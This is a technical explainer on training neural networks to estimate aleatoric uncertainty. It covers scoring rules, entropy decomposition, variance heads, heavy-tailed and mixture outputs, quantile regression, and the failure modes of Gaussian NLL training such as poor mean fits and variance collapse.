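# Training neural networks to estimate aleatoric uncertainty: variance heads, Bayesian networks, ensemble distillation and evidential networks

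## What aleatoric uncertainty is and what training can reveal about it

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that remains even when its true probabilities are known. The standard example is the toss of a fair coin, where knowing that the coin is fair does not help anyone predict the result. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast the coin toss with the meaning of the Swahili word *kichwa*. A person who speaks no Swahili may give even odds to "head" and "tail", as for a coin toss, but a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty.

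A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by lowering a loss (a measure of error) over a collection of examples. In its simplest form, it returns a single best guess. The reason that guess is uncertain matters when the user can do something other than accept it. For instance, operators might collect more examples where the network has learned too little, but this won't help where the outcomes themselves are noisy.

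### The conditional distribution

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input $x$ with an outcome, or label, $y$. The conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$ gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes among all cases with the input $x$. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of this distribution, while epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which distribution it is.

Suppose a sensor measures the distance to a wall two metres away, and repeated readings scatter around 2.00 metres with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. That scatter is the aleatoric uncertainty of the next reading. The noise is homoscedastic if the scatter is the same at every distance and heteroscedastic if it grows with distance. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) expect heteroscedastic noise when a network estimates depth from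 images, because the estimate should be far more uncertain for a picture of a featureless wall than for one with rich texture and strong vanishing lines.

Labels can be noisy even when no measuring instrument is involved. Suppose 60% of annotators would call the animal in a blurred photograph a wolf and 40% would call it a dog. Then $p(y \mid x) = (0.6, 0.4)$, and someone who knew these probabilities exactly still could not predict the next annotator's answer with certainty.

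Two numbers commonly summarise the spread: the variance for a measured quantity, and for classes the Shannon entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the photograph has 0.97 bits, and a certain outcome has zero. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives both variance and entropy from one rule, that the uncertainty in a belief is the smallest expected loss that anyone holding it can achieve. This minimum is the variance when the loss is squared error, and the entropy when it is the logarithmic loss described below.

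A network only has an estimate of $p(y \mid x)$, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide the gap between that estimate and the truth into two parts. Approximation uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as examples accumulate. Model uncertainty arises when no setting of the weights can reproduce the true distribution, so more examples do not reduce it. Model uncertainty can be mistaken for noise. For example, if $y = x^2$ exactly, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting straight line with a constant noise variance is flat at $1/3$. The fitted variance is $4/45$, about 0.09, even though the data contain no noise, because the line cannot follow the curve.

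Researchers disagree about whether this error is aleatoric or epistemic. According to Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, some define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that remains for the best model in the chosen class, which would include the curvature, while others count only the true spread at each input. Only the second definition matches $p(y \mid x)$, and under it the curvature is epistemic. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that methods built to separate the two uncertainties often neglect this model bias.

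### Irreducible relative to the recorded inputs

Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often call irreducible, is irreducible only while the set of recorded inputs stays fixed. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of predicting how far different cars travel on a highway in a given time without measuring their speed. The distances look random, and observing more cars won't change that. Recording each car's speed would explain most of the variation.

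The structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, made this dependence part of the definition. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the modeller sees none. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another. Kirchhof and colleagues apply the point to chatbots. When a vague question leaves several answers open, the uncertainty is aleatoric given only that text, but a chatbot that can ask a follow-up question can obtain the missing information.

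A new feature that carries information about $y$ lowers aleatoric uncertainty on average. For any extra feature $z$, the average entropy of $y$ given $x$ and $z$ is at most the average entropy given $x$ alone. The uncertainty can still rise in particular cases. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a property that looks almost impossible to sell until the location is added, which shows that it is a Park Avenue penthouse and moves the probability of a sale towards one half. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 such listings is a penthouse that sells half the time, and that the rest never sell. Without the location, every listing has a sale probability of 0.005 and an entropy of about 0.045 bits. With the location, the penthouse has an entropy of 1 bit and the others have none, so the average falls to 0.01 bits. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a model with more features is also harder to fit,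 so epistemic uncertainty grows as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

Reducibility also fails as a definition of epistemic uncertainty, which Kendall and Gal describe as the kind that enough data can explain away. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where more of the same training data never removes it. All the training data come from one setting, where every label is a fair coin flip. In a second setting, the label always equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, fixed in advance. A prediction for the second setting carries one bit of uncertainty, and none of it is aleatoric, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. A million more examples from the first setting would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single example from the second would remove it. It is safer to define the two uncertainties by what the predictor would have to know, and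 to ask separately which data would supply that knowledge.

### Why single labels can teach a distribution

Most datasets hold one label per input. The blurred photograph appears once, labelled "wolf", so the dataset doesn't contain the 60% figure. Training can still recover that figure because of a property of the loss.

The likelihood of an outcome is the probability, or for continuous quantities the density, that a model gave to it. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called log loss, is minus its logarithm. If the network outputs probabilities $q$ where the true ones are $p$, the expected NLL is

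$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k \;=\; H(p) + \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$. With natural logarithms, the inequality $\log t \le t - 1$ gives

$$\sum_k p_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k} \;\le\; \sum_k p_k \left(\frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1\right) \;\le\; 0 ,$$

with equality only when $q = p$. So the divergence is never negative, and the expected loss has its minimum exactly at the true distribution. The value at the minimum is $H(p)$, the aleatoric uncertainty itself. For the photograph, an output of (0.6, 0.4) costs 0.97 bits on average and an overconfident (0.9, 0.1) costs 1.42.

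A loss with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule. In their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) state the result that training relies on. The expected value of a strictly proper score over random pairs of inputs and outcomes is lowest only when the prediction equals the conditional distribution at almost every input, and no other scores guarantee this. The Brier score, which is the squared error of a predicted probability, is also strictly proper. Squared error on a point prediction is not, because it identifies only the conditional mean. Regression networks therefore need an extra output, such as a variance head, to report noise.

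The result concerns an expectation over unlimited data. On a finite training set where every input is different, a network achieves the lowest possible NLL by giving probability 1 to each observed label, which amounts to reporting no noise. Pooling similar inputs prevents this. A network that cannot treat the photograph differently from a thousand similar ones, of which 600 are labelled "wolf", does best by assigning "wolf" a probability of 0.6 for all of them. Training therefore needs enough data and a network flexible enough to follow the real differences between inputs, but regularised or stopped early enough that it does not memorise individual labels. The resulting noise estimate is itself uncertain. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, make the same observation about wind loads on buildings. The wind is random, but engineers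 infer its statistics from historical records, and their estimates improve as the records grow.

### Calibration and what it can hide

The usual check on such probabilities is calibration, which requires that among all inputs that receive the output $q$, the outcomes occur with frequencies $q$. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. Similarly, a predicted variance should match the average squared error on the inputs that received it.

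A calibrated forecast can still be close to useless. For example, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the probability every day is calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that such climatological forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, which is the concentration of probability on a few outcomes.

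Calibration alone does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) illustrates this with a model that predicts from X-rays whether a broken bone will need a cast. Suppose the model answers 50% for a large group of scans. If every scan is truly ambiguous, the uncertainty is wholly aleatoric. If half the patients clearly need a cast and half clearly do not, but the model cannot tell which is which, the uncertainty is wholly epistemic. The 50% answer is calibrated in both cases.

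Log loss does somewhat reward the finer answer. A calibrated model's expected NLL equals the average entropy of its outputs, so a model that learned to sort the mixed group would cut its loss on those scans from 1 bit to zero. But if the model cannot sort them, and no scan appears twice, single labels look like coin flips in both groups. A second, independent opinion on each scan would distinguish the groups, because the two doctors disagree half the time in the ambiguous group and never in the mixed group.

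### Second-order distributions and the entropy decomposition

A single probability vector cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin about which nothing is known, because the vector is (0.5, 0.5) for both. Many methods therefore use a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over possible probability vectors. In an ensemble, several networks are trained separately for the same task, and their predicted vectors together form such a distribution. A Bayesian network keeps a distribution over its weights, which gives a distribution over its predictions.

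For classification, the standard closed-form second-order distribution is the Dirichlet. It has one positive concentration $\alpha_k$ per class and gives a probability vector $\pi$ a density proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$. If $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the concentrations, the average vector has entries $m_k = \alpha_k / \alpha_0$, and each entry has variance $m_k(1 - m_k)/(\alpha_0 + 1)$. The ratios between the concentrations determine the average prediction, and their sum determines how tightly the probability vectors cluster around it. For a coin toss, which has two classes, concentrations (1, 1) spread belief evenly over all probabilities of heads, while (50, 50) put nearly all of it close to 1/2.

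The entropy decomposition turns any second-order distribution into two numbers. With $\bar\pi$ for the average of the candidate vectors and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the candidates,

$$H(\bar\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,H(\pi) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi) .$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the candidates estimates the aleatoric part. Their average divergence from their mean measures how much they disagree, and this estimates the epistemic part. It also equals the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of candidate.

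Suppose one model outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another outputs (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's output has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the models. If both models output (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. For a Dirichlet, the aleatoric term has a closed form, $\sum_k m_k\left(\psi(\alpha_0 + 1) - \psi(\alpha_k + 1)\right)$ in nats, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

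| Candidate distributions | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models: (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two models: both (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two models: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Dirichlet (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Dirichlet (50, 50) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The Dirichlet (1, 1) describes a state of no information about the coin, yet the formula still counts 0.72 of the one bit of total uncertainty as aleatoric. The coin may have two heads, in which case its true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that with finite data the "aleatoric" term only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and the estimate can be poor. In the third row, two certain models contradict each other, which is the largest possible disagreement. But Kirchhof and colleagues report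 that on a rival view, which counts how many candidate models remain, the epistemic uncertainty there is close to its minimum.

A second-order prediction is a mixture of probability vectors. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if this mixture matches the actual mixture of conditional distributions among all inputs that receive the prediction, the aleatoric term equals the true average aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs. Ordinary training does not enforce this condition. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found that the aleatoric and epistemic terms had a rank correlation of 0.78 or more for every method they decomposed on ImageNet.

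### What to check for every method

A single label per input doesn't show how much outcomes vary for that input, so every method for learning aleatoric uncertainty relies on assumptions about the data. One assumption is the form of the noise distribution. Minimizing NLL selects the distribution in the chosen family that is closest to the true one in KL divergence, but its shape can still be badly wrong. For example, if outcomes are −1 or +1 with equal probability, the best-fitting Gaussian has the correct mean of 0 and variance of 1, but its density peaks at 0, a value that never occurs.

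The independence of the labels, and the extent to which neighbouring inputs share their noise, both enter one short calculation. Let two nearby inputs have readings $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ average zero, have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and have correlation $\rho$. Half the expected squared difference between the readings is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}(y_1 - y_2)^2 \;=\; \sigma^2(1 - \rho) + \tfrac12\left(f(x_1) - f(x_2)\right)^2 .$$

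Comparing neighbours gives the noise variance when the errors are independent and $f$ is nearly flat. If $f$ changes quickly between the two inputs, the comparison counts that change as noise. If the errors move together, as when a sensor is misaligned for a whole day or annotators copy one another, most of the noise cancels out and the estimate is too low. If the two inputs have different noise levels, the estimate is their average, which is wrong for both. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) lists measurement error, omitted variables and data that are not independent among the sources to examine before splitting uncertainty into two parts.

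The last assumption is that test inputs resemble training inputs. Proper scoring constrains predictions only where there are training data, so the variance or entropy that a network outputs elsewhere is extrapolation. Kendall and Gal therefore warn that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. The problem is nearly as severe for rare kinds of input as for absent ones. Young shows that $n$ training examples provide almost no information about a setting that supplies much less than one example in $n$. If one input in 10,000 comes from such a setting, a training set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such inputs.

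## Predicting a variance alongside the mean

The standard variance head dates from 1994, when Nix and Weigend's *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* described a network with one output for the mean and one for the variance, both trained with a single loss. Later methods generally keep this design and modify the training, according to *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026).

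### The two outputs and the loss

Let $\mu(x)$ be the predicted mean and $v(x)$ the predicted variance. A variance must be positive, but the raw output of a network can be any number. Nix and Weigend therefore pass the second raw output, $s(x)$, through an exponential, $v = e^{s}$, so $s$ is the log-variance. Kendall and Gal also predict the log-variance, and note that this avoids a possible division by zero in the loss. Another common choice is the softplus function, $\log(1 + e^{s})$, which is always positive but grows more slowly than the exponential.

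In Nix and Weigend's network, the variance output has its own hidden layer, which receives both the raw input and the features the network uses to predict the mean. They got worse results without this layer, because the network then had to estimate the variance from features suited to the mean.

The method assumes that the outcome at each input follows a Gaussian distribution and that the errors on different examples are independent. The loss for one example is the Gaussian NLL,

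$$L = \tfrac12 \log v(x) + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\,v(x)} ,$$

leaving out a constant that does not affect training. If $v$ is the same for every input, minimizing $L$ over $\mu$ is ordinary least squares.

### Why the variance needs no labels

The training data contain outcomes but no measured variances. The derivatives of the loss show how the network can learn the variance anyway:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{v}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{v - (y - \mu)^2}{2v^2} .$$

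Training moves each output against its derivative. It therefore raises $v$ when the squared error is larger than $v$ and lowers $v$ when the squared error is smaller, so the squared error acts as the missing label. Averaged over the possible outcomes at $x$, the second derivative is zero only at

$$v^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y - \mu(x))^2 \mid x\right].$$

The average derivative is negative below $v^*$ and positive above it, so the best variance is $v^*$, the expected squared error. If $\mu$ is the true conditional mean, $v^*$ is the true noise variance.

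Suppose the squared error at some input averages 4. The loss for three possible predictions of the variance is:

| Predicted variance | Log-variance term | Error term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 0.13 | 1.51 |

Predicting a variance four times too small raises the loss by 0.81 above its minimum, compared with 0.32 for a variance four times too large. Because the loss is linear in the squared error, squared errors of 0, 1 and 11 give the same average loss as three squared errors of 4 when the predicted variance is the same. The network can therefore learn the variance from one label per input, as long as it pools inputs with similar noise.

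Nix and Weigend tested the method on a curve with known noise variance, which they set between 0.02 and about 1.02 depending on the input. They trained on 1,000 points and evaluated on 100,000 new ones. The errors were within one predicted standard deviation 67.0% of the time and within two 94.6% of the time. With the true mean and standard deviations, the figures were 68.4% and 95.4%.

They trained in three phases, because a large error early in training may only mean that the network has not yet fitted the mean. They first fitted the mean on half the data with a constant variance. Then they froze the mean and fitted the variance to the squared errors on the other half, because a network that has partly memorised its training labels makes errors on them that are too small. Finally, they split the data again and trained both outputs together.

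### Down-weighting noisy points

The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean contains the factor $1/v$, so a point with a predicted variance of 16 produces a gradient one sixteenth as large as a point with the same error and a predicted variance of 1. Kendall and Gal call this effect loss attenuation.

Weighting points by the inverse of their noise variance can make an estimate more precise. Suppose two independent sensors measure the same distance, with noise variances of 1 and 16. The plain average of their readings has a variance of 4.25, which is higher than that of the better sensor alone. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance reduces this to 0.94. Nix and Weigend saw a similar gain in their test, where the squared error on new points, as a fraction of the total variance, fell from 0.593 with ordinary least squares to 0.570. The true curve had an error of 0.563.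 The fit improved mostly where the noise was low, and became slightly worse where it was high.

Kendall and Gal consider attenuation a benefit because it makes training more robust to wrong labels. The log-variance term limits the effect, since without it the network could reach zero loss by predicting infinite variance everywhere. They also stress that the weighting follows from the probabilistic model rather than being ad hoc.

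However, the weight depends only on the input, so attenuation does little about a single mistyped label on a kind of input that is usually labelled correctly. It helps when a recognisable kind of input, such as a reflective surface in a depth image, tends to have bad labels. It can also suppress points that are difficult but not noisy. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that, in a dataset for predicting object motion, the points the network had effectively ignored were the most important ones to model.

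### The variance includes the model's own errors

Let $m(x)$ be the true conditional mean and $\sigma^2(x)$ the true noise variance. Since $y - m(x)$ averages zero, the best variance splits into two parts:

$$v^*(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \left(\mu(x) - m(x)\right)^2 .$$

If the distance sensor has a noise of 3 centimetres and the network's predicted mean is always 4 centimetres too high, the best variance is 9 + 16 = 25, so the network reports a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The expected loss would be the same if the mean were correct and the noise were 5 centimetres. Jordahn and colleagues write that the variance "absorbs the total predictive residual error", all of which the method treats as aleatoric. Errors that the network makes on its training data therefore inflate the noise estimate, and memorising the labels shrinks it.

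Nix and Weigend used this property in a second experiment, where they predicted the intensity of a laser. The only known noise was rounding to whole numbers, an error of at most 0.5. The predicted standard deviations reached 6.92, and Nix and Weigend took the excess to show where the model was poor. A recent example is *TORRCH* (2026), which uses a network to reconstruct the distribution of ionised hydrogen in the early universe. *TORRCH* reports that, as training went on, the network increasingly assigned high uncertainty to the regions that were difficult to reconstruct.

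For many users, the total expected error is the useful quantity. For example, astronomers search for planets by looking for the slight dimming of a star as a planet passes in front of it. Salinas, Brahm and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Transit Parameter Estimation with Calibrated Uncertainties*, trained a network to estimate the depth, duration and midpoint of one such dimming, with a mean and a log standard deviation for each. They simulated 300,000 brightness records and held back 45,000 for testing. The average errors were 170 parts per million in depth, 0.88 hours in duration and 1.53 hours in the midpoint. After they rescaled the predicted standard deviations using separate validation data, the 68% intervals contained the true value 72%, 70% and 73% of the time, so they were slightly too wide.

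The labels in these simulations are exact, so the uncertainty comes from noise in the brightness record, which leaves several depths and durations compatible with the same input. The coverage figures hold for stars that resemble the simulated ones. Salinas and colleagues also tested the network on 120 confirmed planets. It misplaced the midpoint by more than ten hours for one planet, while a conventional curve-fitting method did so for 12. The median errors of the two methods were similar.

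### Heavier tails

The Gaussian is one of several noise models that a network can output. They differ in their tails (how probable extreme errors are), symmetry and number of peaks.

| Noise model | Outputs | Tails | Symmetry | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mean, variance | Very thin | Assumed | One |
| Laplace | Median, scale | Exponential | Assumed | One |
| Student-t | Centre, scale, degrees of freedom | Heavy, adjustable | Assumed | One |
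| Gaussian mixture | Weight, mean and variance per component | Thin beyond the widest component | Not assumed | Several |
| Quantiles | One value per chosen level | Unspecified beyond the outer levels | Not assumed | Any number |

A Laplace distribution with scale $b$ has variance $2b^2$ and gives the loss $\log 2b + |y - \mu|/b$. This loss is lowest in expectation when $\mu$ is the conditional median and $b$ is the expected absolute error. Kendall and Gal derived the Gaussian loss but used the Laplace version for regression in their experiments, because absolute error typically worked better on vision tasks.

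The Student-t distribution has a third parameter, the degrees of freedom $\nu$. Low values give heavy tails, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as $\nu$ grows. With a scale $\tau$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\nu + 1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{\nu \tau^2}\right) + \log \tau + c(\nu),$$

where $c(\nu)$ depends only on the degrees of freedom. *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025) trains a network to output all three parameters and keeps $\nu$ above 1. The scale is not a standard deviation. The variance is $\tau^2 \nu/(\nu - 2)$ if $\nu$ is above 2, and infinite otherwise.

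Under the Gaussian loss, a label's pull on the prediction grows in proportion to its error. Under the Laplace loss the pull is constant, and under the Student-t loss it rises and then falls. With $\nu = 5$ and $\tau = 1$, the Student-t pull is 1.00 for an error of 1, peaks at about 1.34 for an error of 2.2, and drops to 0.57 for an error of 10. A Student-t output thus offers some protection against isolated mistyped labels that attenuation cannot catch.

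It is less clear whether heavy tails are a safe default. *Mask2Cause* (2026) describes a network that infers which variables in a time series influence which others, in some cases only through their variance. With heavy-tailed noise, switching from the Gaussian to the Student-t loss raised the F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of the recovered links, from 0.495 to 0.815. With Gaussian noise, the same switch lowered it from 0.970 to 0.539. By contrast, Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood distributions*, found that a Student-t with $\nu$ fixed at 5 generally predicted better than a Gaussian in Bayesian networks, whatever the true noise. However, they scored predictions, and took the width of the distribution from the spread of the network's random samples instead of a variance head. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well a Student-t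 output measures noise.

### Several peaks

Suppose a drive takes about 20 minutes when a drawbridge is down and about 40 when it is up, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes in each case. The two cases are equally likely, and the network's inputs don't include the state of the bridge. The best single Gaussian has a mean of 30 minutes and a variance of 4 + 100 = 104, or a standard deviation of 10.2 minutes. The mean and variance are both correct, and all of the variance is aleatoric given the recorded inputs. But this Gaussian gives a 38% chance to a drive of 25 to 35 minutes, when the true chance is 0.6%. A Laplace output does no better, since any centre well inside the gap has almost the same expected absolute error, about 10 minutes.

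A mixture density network can represent both peaks. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, has the network output the weights $\alpha_i$, means $\mu_i$ and variances $v_i$ of several Gaussians, and trains it on

$$L = -\log \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \mathcal{N}\left(y;\, \mu_i(x), v_i(x)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. A softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. With a single component this is Nix and Weigend's network. For the drawbridge, two components reduce the expected NLL from 3.74 to 2.81 nats.

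Problems with several correct answers often arise when a network has to infer causes from effects. Bishop generated 1,000 points from $x = t + 0.3\sin(2\pi t)$ plus a little noise, and trained networks to recover $t$ from $x$. For middle values of $x$, three different values of $t$ are possible. The network trained with least squares returned an average of the three, which need not be a solution. A single Gaussian with a variable width still described this region badly, but a three-component mixture recovered all three branches. The user has to choose the number of components, although five gave almost the same result as three here.

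Bishop's second example was a robot arm with two joints and a total length of 1, which can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down. A least-squares network that predicted the joint angles had a root-mean-square position error of 0.0578, compared with 0.0053 for a network with two mixture components.

### Quantiles without a noise model

Quantile regression drops the assumption about the shape of the noise. The $\tau$-quantile of an outcome is the value that it falls below with probability $\tau$, and the network has one output $q$ for each chosen level. (Here $\tau$ is a probability, not the Student-t scale.) Each output has its own pinball loss,

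$$\rho_\tau(y - q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, an outcome above the prediction costs nine times as much as one equally far below it, which pushes the prediction upwards. For a continuous outcome with cumulative distribution $F$, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $q$ is

$$(1 - \tau)\,F(q) - \tau\,(1 - F(q)) = F(q) - \tau ,$$

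which is zero exactly at the $\tau$-quantile. At $\tau = 0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error, and the output is the median.

Quantiles can show skew, because the upper and lower ones may lie at different distances from the median. They can also show a gap between peaks, but only if the network predicts enough of them. For the drawbridge, the 5% and 95% quantiles are 17.4 and 42.6 minutes, which would also fit a single broad peak. The 45% and 55% quantiles are 22.6 and 37.4 minutes, so only a tenth of drives fall in the roughly 15 minutes between them. The outputs don't describe the tails beyond the outermost quantiles.

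Separately predicted quantiles can also cross, so that the 60% quantile is below the 55% one. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (Brettin and Zanna, 2026) adds a penalty equal to the amount by which any quantile exceeds the quantile at the next higher level. On one synthetic dataset, this reduced the share of predictions with crossings from more than 25% to less than 3%.

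Brettin and Zanna also measured how much the Gaussian assumption worsens predictions on real weather data. They used the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score that equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. For daily maximum temperatures at 1,501 weather stations, the quantile network had a better average score than a Gaussian mean-variance network at 836 stations, but the difference was statistically significant at only 19. Each station had fewer than 2,000 test days, so the tests could have missed small differences. For rainfall, which cannot be negative and is far from Gaussian, they had about 22,000 test samples. There the quantile network was clearly better, and the Gaussian network scored worst, behind even a network that predicted a single value.

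## Why variance training fails and how it is repaired

With unlimited data, the Gaussian NLL is lowest when the network predicts the true mean and the true noise variance. In practice, the predicted mean can stay far from the truth, the predicted variance can shrink to zero, or the network can lose the information it needs to predict the noise. Most repairs change the loss, the penalties or the gradients. Recent experiments suggest that large networks often need none of these changes, because fitting or rescaling the variance on held-out data works about as well.

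### Poor fits of the mean

Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on the curve $0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With squared error, the network found the best possible mean within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian NLL, the mean was still badly wrong after 10 million. They also tried other optimisers for 2 million updates each, and none brought the root-mean-square error below 0.1, ten times the noise's standard deviation.

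The true curve still has the lowest loss, so the problem is how training moves towards it. The network first learned roughly the best straight line and raised the predicted variance to match the errors around it. Errors above and below the line balanced, so training did little to bend it. When one part of the curve began to fit, the predicted variance fell there, which changed the balance between regions.

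The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu - y)/v$. Once the variance matches the squared error, the size of this derivative is

$$\frac{|\mu - y|}{v} \approx \frac{|\mu - y|}{(\mu - y)^2} = \frac{1}{|\mu - y|} ,$$

so points with smaller errors produce larger gradients. Suppose the error is 0.3 in one region and 0.01 in another. Under squared error, the poorly fitted region has gradients 30 times as large as the other. Under the NLL its gradients are 30 times smaller, about 3.3 against 100.

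The mean is trained as if by squared error on points drawn with probability proportional to $1/v$. In the sine example, the effective probability of drawing a given point from the poorly fitted region fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. This is Kendall and Gal's loss attenuation, but here it reduces the weight of errors that the network could still remove.

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a modified loss, β-NLL, which partly or wholly cancels the weighting:

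$$L_\beta = \lfloor v^\beta \rfloor \left( \tfrac12 \log v + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2v} \right).$$

The brackets mark a stop-gradient, which means that training uses the current value of $v^\beta$ but treats it as a constant when taking derivatives. The derivatives are then

$$\frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{v^{1-\beta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial v} = \frac{v - (y - \mu)^2}{2v^{2-\beta}} .$$

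On average, the derivative with respect to $v$ is zero when $v$ equals the expected squared error, so the variance has the same target as before. This requires the stop-gradient. Without it, setting $\beta = 1$ would give the loss $\tfrac12 v \log v + \tfrac12 (y - \mu)^2$, which is lowest at $v = 1/e$ whatever the errors are.

| β | Weight on a point's error | Relative weight of points with variances 0.01 and 1 |
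|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary NLL) | $1/v$ | 100 to 1 |
| 0.5 | $1/\sqrt{v}$ | 10 to 1 |
| 1 (as in squared error) | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with $\beta = 0.5$. In their object-motion task, this reduced the error of the mean from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as with squared error (0.0068). On a dataset of building energy use, the error fell from 2.25 to 1.12, though it was lower still with squared error (0.92). The value of $L_\beta$ itself does not measure the quality of a fit, so they advise monitoring progress with the ordinary NLL.

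β-NLL can make results worse. On the yacht dataset, which has only 308 examples, $\beta = 0.5$ raised the error from 1.22 to 2.35. In a test of depth estimation from images, it reduced the error slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but lowered the average log-likelihood from −4.5 to −7.5. On the object-motion task, a Student-t output had a higher log-likelihood than β-NLL (11.3 against 9.3) but more than twice the error. The best β depends on whether the high-variance points are noisy or only difficult, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

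Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, change the outputs instead. Their network predicts the Gaussian's natural parameters, $\eta_1 = \mu/v$ and $\eta_2 = -1/(2v)$, for which the derivatives of the NLL are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_1} = \mu - y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_2} = v + \mu^2 - y^2 .$$

Neither derivative involves dividing by the variance. The loss is also convex in the two outputs together, though not in the network's weights. Immer and colleagues found that training this way could be more stable. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle-physics paper, independently compared three losses on data without noise. The natural parameters gave the least accurate predictions, and the ordinary Gaussian NLL gave the most accurate, ahead of squared error, so the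 NLL does not always make the predicted mean worse.

### Variance collapse

A network with enough weights can fit its mean curve through every training label, including the noise. The squared errors are then zero, and the loss for each example is $\tfrac12 \log v$, which falls without limit as the variance $v$ approaches zero. The derivative of this loss, $1/(2v)$, grows as $v$ shrinks, so the variance collapses faster and faster. By the end of training, the network predicts almost no noise, however noisy the labels are.

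A network that does not memorise every label can still underestimate the noise. Suppose its predicted mean at some input is effectively the average of $k$ nearby labels, including that input's own, and all $k$ labels have the same true mean and noise variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error on that input's label is then $\sigma^2(1 - 1/k)$. A variance estimate fitted to this error is 10% too low with ten labels and 50% too low with two.

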